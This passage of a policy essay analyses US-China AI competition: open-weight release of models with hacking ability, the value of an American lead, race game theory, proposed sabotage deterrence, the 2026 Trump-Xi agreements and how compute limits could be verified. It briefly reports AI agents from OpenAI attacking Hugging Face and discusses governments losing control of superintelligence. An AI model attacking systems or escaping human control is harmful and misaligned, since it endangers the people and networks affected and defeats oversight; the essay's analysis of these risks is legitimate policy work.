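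The second policy is to limit what developers publish. UK AISI stresses that publication is permanent, since nobody can recall copies or monitor their use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their best hacking models, whereas Z.ai's restrictions lasted two weeks. In October China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software, and restricting AI tools that find flaws. If the final rules treat published weights as exports, Beijing could do more than any American law to delay the free release of dangerous capabilities.

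Open weights also help defenders, who can adapt a model to their own systems and keep their data private. Moonshot argues that open models let people check old software that rarely gets a security review. Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July.

Open models are also cheaper to run. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at the simulated network attack cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A small charity could afford to test its own network at those prices. But an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus, which partly makes up for V4 Pro's weaker abilities.

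For most models, the benefits of publishing the weights probably outweigh the risks. The case for limiting publication is strongest for the few models that can build complete attacks by themselves. Delaying their release by several months would preserve most of the benefits while giving defenders time to fix the worst flaws. The delay would work only if every developer able to build such a model accepted it. In 2026 those developers included at least Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, and American law binds none of them.

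### When a longer American lead does not help

Defenders have until a dangerous capability first becomes freely available, so a longer American lead gives them more time only if nobody else releases that capability before Chinese labs do. The table compares three cases, and assumes that Chinese labs publish their model weights as soon as they catch up.

| American lead | Only Chinese labs publish weights | An American lab also does so after six months | A thief leaks the weights after two months |
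|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 6 months | 2 months |

American labs publish the weights of some models, but not their best ones. OpenAI released an open model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, two days before GPT-5. It scored 141 on Epoch AI's index, against 150 for GPT-5. In December 2026 the best American open model still trailed the best Chinese one, so Chinese labs determine how long the defenders' head start lasts. But the committee chairmen who want to restrict Chinese models in the US also want better American open models to replace them. If an American lab published a frontier model without first removing its dangerous abilities, it would end that head start.

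A thief would probably keep stolen weights secret. Defenders would then still have time to prepare before the capabilities became freely available, but they would already face one well-equipped attacker, quite possibly a foreign government.

How the United States lengthens its lead also matters. Chip controls that slow Chinese labs delay the date when everyone gets the dangerous ability. Faster American progress leaves that date unchanged but brings the first dangerous model sooner, which helps only if its developer shares it with defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If American companies keep their next models entirely to themselves, as some of their staff have discussed, the people who maintain the world's software will gain nothing from the extra months.

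## Is China in the same race, and can the two countries agree on limits?

People who argue about the American lead usually assume that China has the same goal as the United States. Several leading Chinese companies say they are trying to build AGI, but the Chinese government has mostly set targets for using AI in factories, hospitals and offices. The government might accept limits on superintelligence if it isn't racing to build it, but if it is, it might sign an agreement and use the time to catch up.

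### What does Beijing want?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the race to superintelligence is largely a Western story and that Chinese policy centres on applying AI across the economy. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

Official documents give him considerable support. In August 2025 China's State Council issued guidelines for the AI Plus initiative. The guidelines set targets of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but set no date for AGI. At a Communist Party Politburo meeting that April, Xi Jinping had told officials to concentrate on applications.

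Other official statements fit a race better. At the same meeting, Xi called for a "whole-nation" effort to master advanced chips and basic software, meaning that the state would concentrate resources on them. In April 2023 the Politburo told officials to attach importance to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI such as a chatbot, so translators disagree about how ambitious the instruction was. The council's 2017 plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 is still in force.

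Chinese companies are clearer about their aims. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba with Meta among the established companies aiming for superintelligence, and cite Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as saying that AGI is now the company's main objective. In September 2025 Wu told a conference that AGI was only a starting point for reaching superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as his company's goal. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so Wu has a commercial reason to talk about a future that needs a lot of it, but American executives have the same incentive, and people generally believe them.

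State money is harder to interpret. In January 2025 state-backed investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion. That is less than 0.05% of China's annual output, whereas the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of America's in its most expensive year. But the state-owned Bank of China promised the AI industry at least 1 trillion yuan in loans and other financing over five years, and local governments offer subsidies that nobody has fully counted. The total is large, but much of it goes to chips, robots and data centres that China would want even if it had no interest in superintelligence.

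China doesn't look like a country racing to superintelligence. A government in that race would probably concentrate its chips in one or two projects and stop its researchers from publishing, but China's compute is spread among many companies, several of which give away their best models. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country shows the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that the US has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which doesn't look like consistent racing. Even Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wanted America to race, wrote in 2024 of what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party mobilised, suggesting that he thought it hadn't yet done so.

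Beijing has become more protective since then. In late April 2026 it ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion takeover of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. Bloomberg's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026) described the order as a sign of Beijing's ambition to develop AI at home. A government could have that ambition for economic reasons alone.

This evidence suggests that some Chinese companies are racing to AGI, and that their government supports them but has not made superintelligence a national project. The companies' aims matter more for the risk of accidents and misuse, because a model can be dangerous regardless of what the State Council intended. If the concern is that China will use AI to dominate its rivals, the government's aims matter more, and those are harder to observe and could change quickly.

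### How a mistaken belief can start a race

Political scientists call it a "security dilemma" when one country's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. The second country responds, and the first sees the response as proof that it was right to worry. Robert Jervis argued in a 1978 article that the problem is worst when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI is a difficult case because the same data centre can be used to serve customers, design medicines or plan cyberattacks. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles.

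The table shows how a belief alone can start a race. The numbers are illustrative values of each outcome to the United States, and China's values mirror them.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **United States races** | 3 | 1 |

Both countries like mutual restraint best, but each would rather race than be the only one holding back. If p is the probability that China holds back, the United States should hold back when

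4p > 3p + 1 × (1 − p)

which means when p is greater than one half. Suppose the true figure is 70%, but American officials believe it is 30%. They race. Chinese officials see this, lower their own estimate of American restraint and race too. Each country ends up with 1 instead of 4, and the American officials appear to have been right all along.

The result changes if racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Each country then does better to race, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and better information about the rival's intentions can't solve it. The two sides in the American debate often disagree about which of these games the countries are in. People who expect the winner to gain a decisive advantage will value racing alone more highly than people who expect the winner to lose control of its AI.

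There are signs of such a spiral. A week before the two presidents met in September 2026, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported that each country saw the other as the problem. American chip controls have given Beijing a reason to make its own chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s "as they try to build out their own chip stack" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Americans can then cite China's chip programme as evidence of a race.

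But China's ambitions predate American pressure. In 2015, seven years before the main chip controls, Beijing launched "Made in China 2025", an industrial plan that aimed for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. China would still be making chips and training models if the United States had never mentioned a race. American policy probably has more influence on whether Beijing turns that effort into a crash programme for superintelligence.

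### Does a narrow gap help the two sides agree?

The case for negotiating while the gap is small is that neither country can expect to win easily, so both gain from limits. If the gap were large, the trailing country would have little reason to accept a freeze that keeps it behind permanently, and the leader might see no need for one.

The opposing argument is that a small lead makes cheating on an agreement more tempting. If the United States is one month ahead, a short secret project could put China in front, whereas China would have to cheat for much longer to overcome a one-year lead.

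Both effects appear in a simple model. Suppose the two countries agree to stop, with the United States L months ahead, and that a lead of K months would be decisive. One country then cheats in secret at a fraction v of the normal speed, while the other stands still until it finds out. An American cheater reaches a decisive lead after

(K − L)/v

months. A Chinese cheater has to make up the American lead first, so it needs

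(K + L)/v

months. The table assumes that a 12-month lead is decisive and that a hidden project runs at a quarter of normal speed, because the cheater can use only the chips it can hide.

| American lead when both stop | Time China has to catch American cheating | Time the United States has to catch Chinese cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 months | 48 months |
| 4 months | 32 months | 64 months |
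| 8 months | 16 months | 80 months |

A longer American lead makes the agreement safer for the United States but more dangerous for China. Both have to sign, so the country with less time matters more, and it has the most time when the two are level. In this model, a narrow gap therefore makes an agreement easier to reach.

The conclusion depends on K, the size of a decisive lead, and on what governments care about. If a five-month lead were decisive and the United States began cheating when it was four months ahead, China would have only four months to catch it. If Washington minded losing first place at all, it would have to catch China cheating within L/v months, which is 16 months with a four-month lead but only four months with a one-month lead. A small lead is probably not decisive at present, so near-equality should help the two countries agree. An intelligence explosion would weaken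 that argument, and an agreement would matter most then.

Aschenbrenner recommended the opposite order. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he proposed offering China a deal only once America was clearly going to win, because China would then know that "their only option is to come to the table". If China accepted limits, it would get a promise of non-interference and a share in the benefits of superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues object that the United States would first have to reach that point without provoking a preventive war, and would also have to want a safety agreement once it no longer needed one.

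Cold War history supports negotiating as near-equals more than negotiating from a large lead. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union refused, partly because America would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The two countries first signed a treaty limiting their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. But by then spy satellites had also made it possible to count missile silos, so near-equality may not be the only reason they reached an agreement.

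### Restraint or sabotage

Rendall and colleagues think racing is dangerous for the United States because it might lose, it might provoke a war, or the winner might lose control of its AI. They concede that international limits would be hard to verify, but they have more confidence in joint safety research, which could start by including Chinese experts in existing forums. The United States could also share safety methods without any agreement, because it gains nothing if China loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, it shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation.

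The main weakness of this argument is that it relies on China's visible behaviour, and a secret project would not show up in public statements. China's shortage of chips makes a large hidden project less likely, but American restraint becomes riskier the less confident the US is that it would notice one. Some safety methods may also help a rival in a way that permissive action links did not, because a technique that makes AI follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful.

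*The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, reaches a similar conclusion while accepting a belief held by people who want to race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, they argue, rivals have a strong reason to stop the leader by force before it finishes. They add that racing leaves less time to make the AI controllable, and that a victorious government could use it to threaten democracy at home. They therefore think both countries should prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, as in the table with the 3, and that the obstacle is a lack of trust.

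The biggest doubt is whether governments see the stakes this way. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. If they are right, the threat of attack won't restrain a country that wants to race. The danger of losing control remains, but it won't deter a leader who doesn't believe in it.

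In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that countries deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call this form of deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country's rivals might begin by spying on its project, then secretly corrupt its training runs, attack its power supply or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres.

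This kind of deterrence doesn't require a treaty or much trust, and a country that is behind can use it. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that without it, officials could accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than let a rival win. They compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red."

But a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a bid for AI dominance may look like an ordinary research programme. A country would have to decide whether its rival had gone too far, perhaps within weeks and with incomplete intelligence. It might act too late, or start a war over a model that was never a threat. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney are among the sceptics, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that cyberattacks could reliably stop a programme, which would leave a country to choose between giving up and bombing a nuclear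 power. They think a government might risk the bombing if its rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

When the gap is narrow, the country behind has less to fear and so less reason to attack. But if both countries are close to an intelligence explosion, each has to watch for the other to cross that threshold, which could happen at any moment, and has little time to check whether it has. Being able to ask the other government what is happening could then prevent an attack based on a mistake.

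### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The two presidents met three times between May and November 2026. The agreements they announced help the governments talk to each other but don't yet limit what anyone can build.

After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, Trump said he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". When reporters asked which guardrails, he said the ones "that we talk about all the time", according to QOSHE's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails with Xi* (2026). The Wire China reported that the governments agreed to hold further talks on AI. American media had named three topics for the summit: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by people outside governments. Neither government had officially confirmed these topics.

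Trump played down expectations before Xi's visit to Washington in September, saying he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). During the visit, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

On 26 September, both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, scheduled for November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises. The Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) wrote that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what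 each side would tell the other.

Even a vague channel could be useful. If American AI agents attacked a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's attacked Hugging Face in July, Beijing might think the US government was responsible, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But a call only helps if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined one from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A clear rule about what to report would also help. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments adopted a convention that obliges a country to give notice of a nuclear accident that could spread dangerous radiation to another country. The AI channel has no comparable public definition of what to report.

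The White House said the two sides had also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term. This makes later promises harder to interpret, because a limit on superintelligence could apply to any chatbot or, in the older sense of the word, only to systems far more capable than people.

The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). The same day, he told the other APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI, although he acknowledged that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management (IANS's *Trump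 opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026)). He also promised to resist "globalist" efforts to regulate AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach's *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (2026)). Xi again called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026)).

Trump's statements are compatible if he wants a few understandings with Xi but no international rules or regulator. Such understandings could still be useful. In 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed several red lines for AI, including that no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. The two governments could adopt that rule between themselves, though they have not said they will.

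Bessent announced the most specific result the next day. He told CNBC that the agreement requires a person to take part in "any military decisions that SI makes" and bars AI from acting on its own in "major military actions", AsiaOne reported. The first promise is broader because it covers every military decision, not just major ones. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how the agreement will work. The agreement goes further than the one President Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

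| Commitment | Who announced it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident channel, September | Both governments | Which incidents count, and what each side must disclose |
| AI dialogue, September | Both governments | Whether it can produce any limits |
| Memorandum on military crises, September | China's foreign ministry | Its terms; the two sides had agreed to sign it later |
| "Minimum guardrails", November | Trump | What "minimum" means |
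| Human involvement in military decisions, November | Bessent | Which decisions, and how anyone would check |

None of these is a treaty, and either president could abandon them without breaking a law. The incident channel and the dialogue have the firmest basis, since both governments put them in writing. The United States tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, so the talks haven't stopped it from trying to extend its lead. The presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

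### What could inspectors check?

The promise about military decisions would be among the hardest to verify. A drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other. An inspector who saw a person press a button couldn't tell whether that person had time to think. The incentive to break the promise may also grow as the gap between the two countries widens. Rendall and colleagues point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating nuclear launch decisions, and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker countries that are losing ground.

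Large training runs are easier to find, because they need many chips and a lot of electricity. If a run takes C calculations, and each chip performs s calculations a second and does useful work for a fraction u of the time, the number of chips needed to finish in t seconds is

C/(u × s × t)

California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10^15 a second, and it is reasonable to assume that it averages 40% of that speed during training. At that rate, reaching the law's threshold in 100 days would take about 29,000 H100s. They would draw roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. Satellites and electricity records could reveal a site like that, but they couldn't show what the chips were computing.

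Smaller training runs are much easier to hide. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 calculations to train, which fewer than 1,200 H100s could do in 100 days. A company could fit that many chips into an ordinary data centre.

To find out what the chips are doing, inspectors need access to them. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. The owner would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would check that the snapshots matched the records. They wouldn't have to examine every chip. If a forbidden run uses a fraction f of a country's chips, and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one chip that took part is

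1 − (1 − f)^n

If a training run uses 1% of the chips, checking 300 chips at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that was used in it. Inspectors would have to repeat the checks often enough to catch a run before the owner could hide the evidence. Both countries would also have to let foreigners near their most valuable technology.

Sampling works only if inspectors know where all the chips are. Chipmakers can count what they sell, and very few factories can make the most advanced chips, so a register of new ones is feasible. Chips already in use are a bigger problem. A secret run of 10^26 calculations would need less than 5% of the computing power that, by Epoch AI's estimate, smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

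Better methods will also make a fixed limit on training less effective. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold a year. A model that takes 10^26 calculations today would take only as many as R1 did after

ln 25 / ln 3 ≈ 2.9 years

If AI speeds up the research, the time will be shorter. Governments could lower the limit each year, but would then have to inspect more sites, and smaller ones. Rendall and colleagues expect that improved algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware. This kind of verification could therefore support a pause of a few years better than a permanent ban.

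A limit on training runs would also miss much of the work that could lead to an intelligence explosion, because AI agents do research mostly by running existing models. A cap on each country's total computing power would cover both training and running models, and would be simpler to check. But it would fix the ratio between the two countries' compute, and the United States now has about seven times as much as China. China would be unlikely to accept that ratio for long, and the United States would be reluctant to accept a smaller lead.

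Export controls make China's AI chips harder to count because they give Chinese companies a reason to hide their best ones. Any company that declared smuggled chips to an inspector would be admitting to a violation of American law. To verify limits on AI, the United States would probably first have to promise not to punish China for chips it had already acquired.
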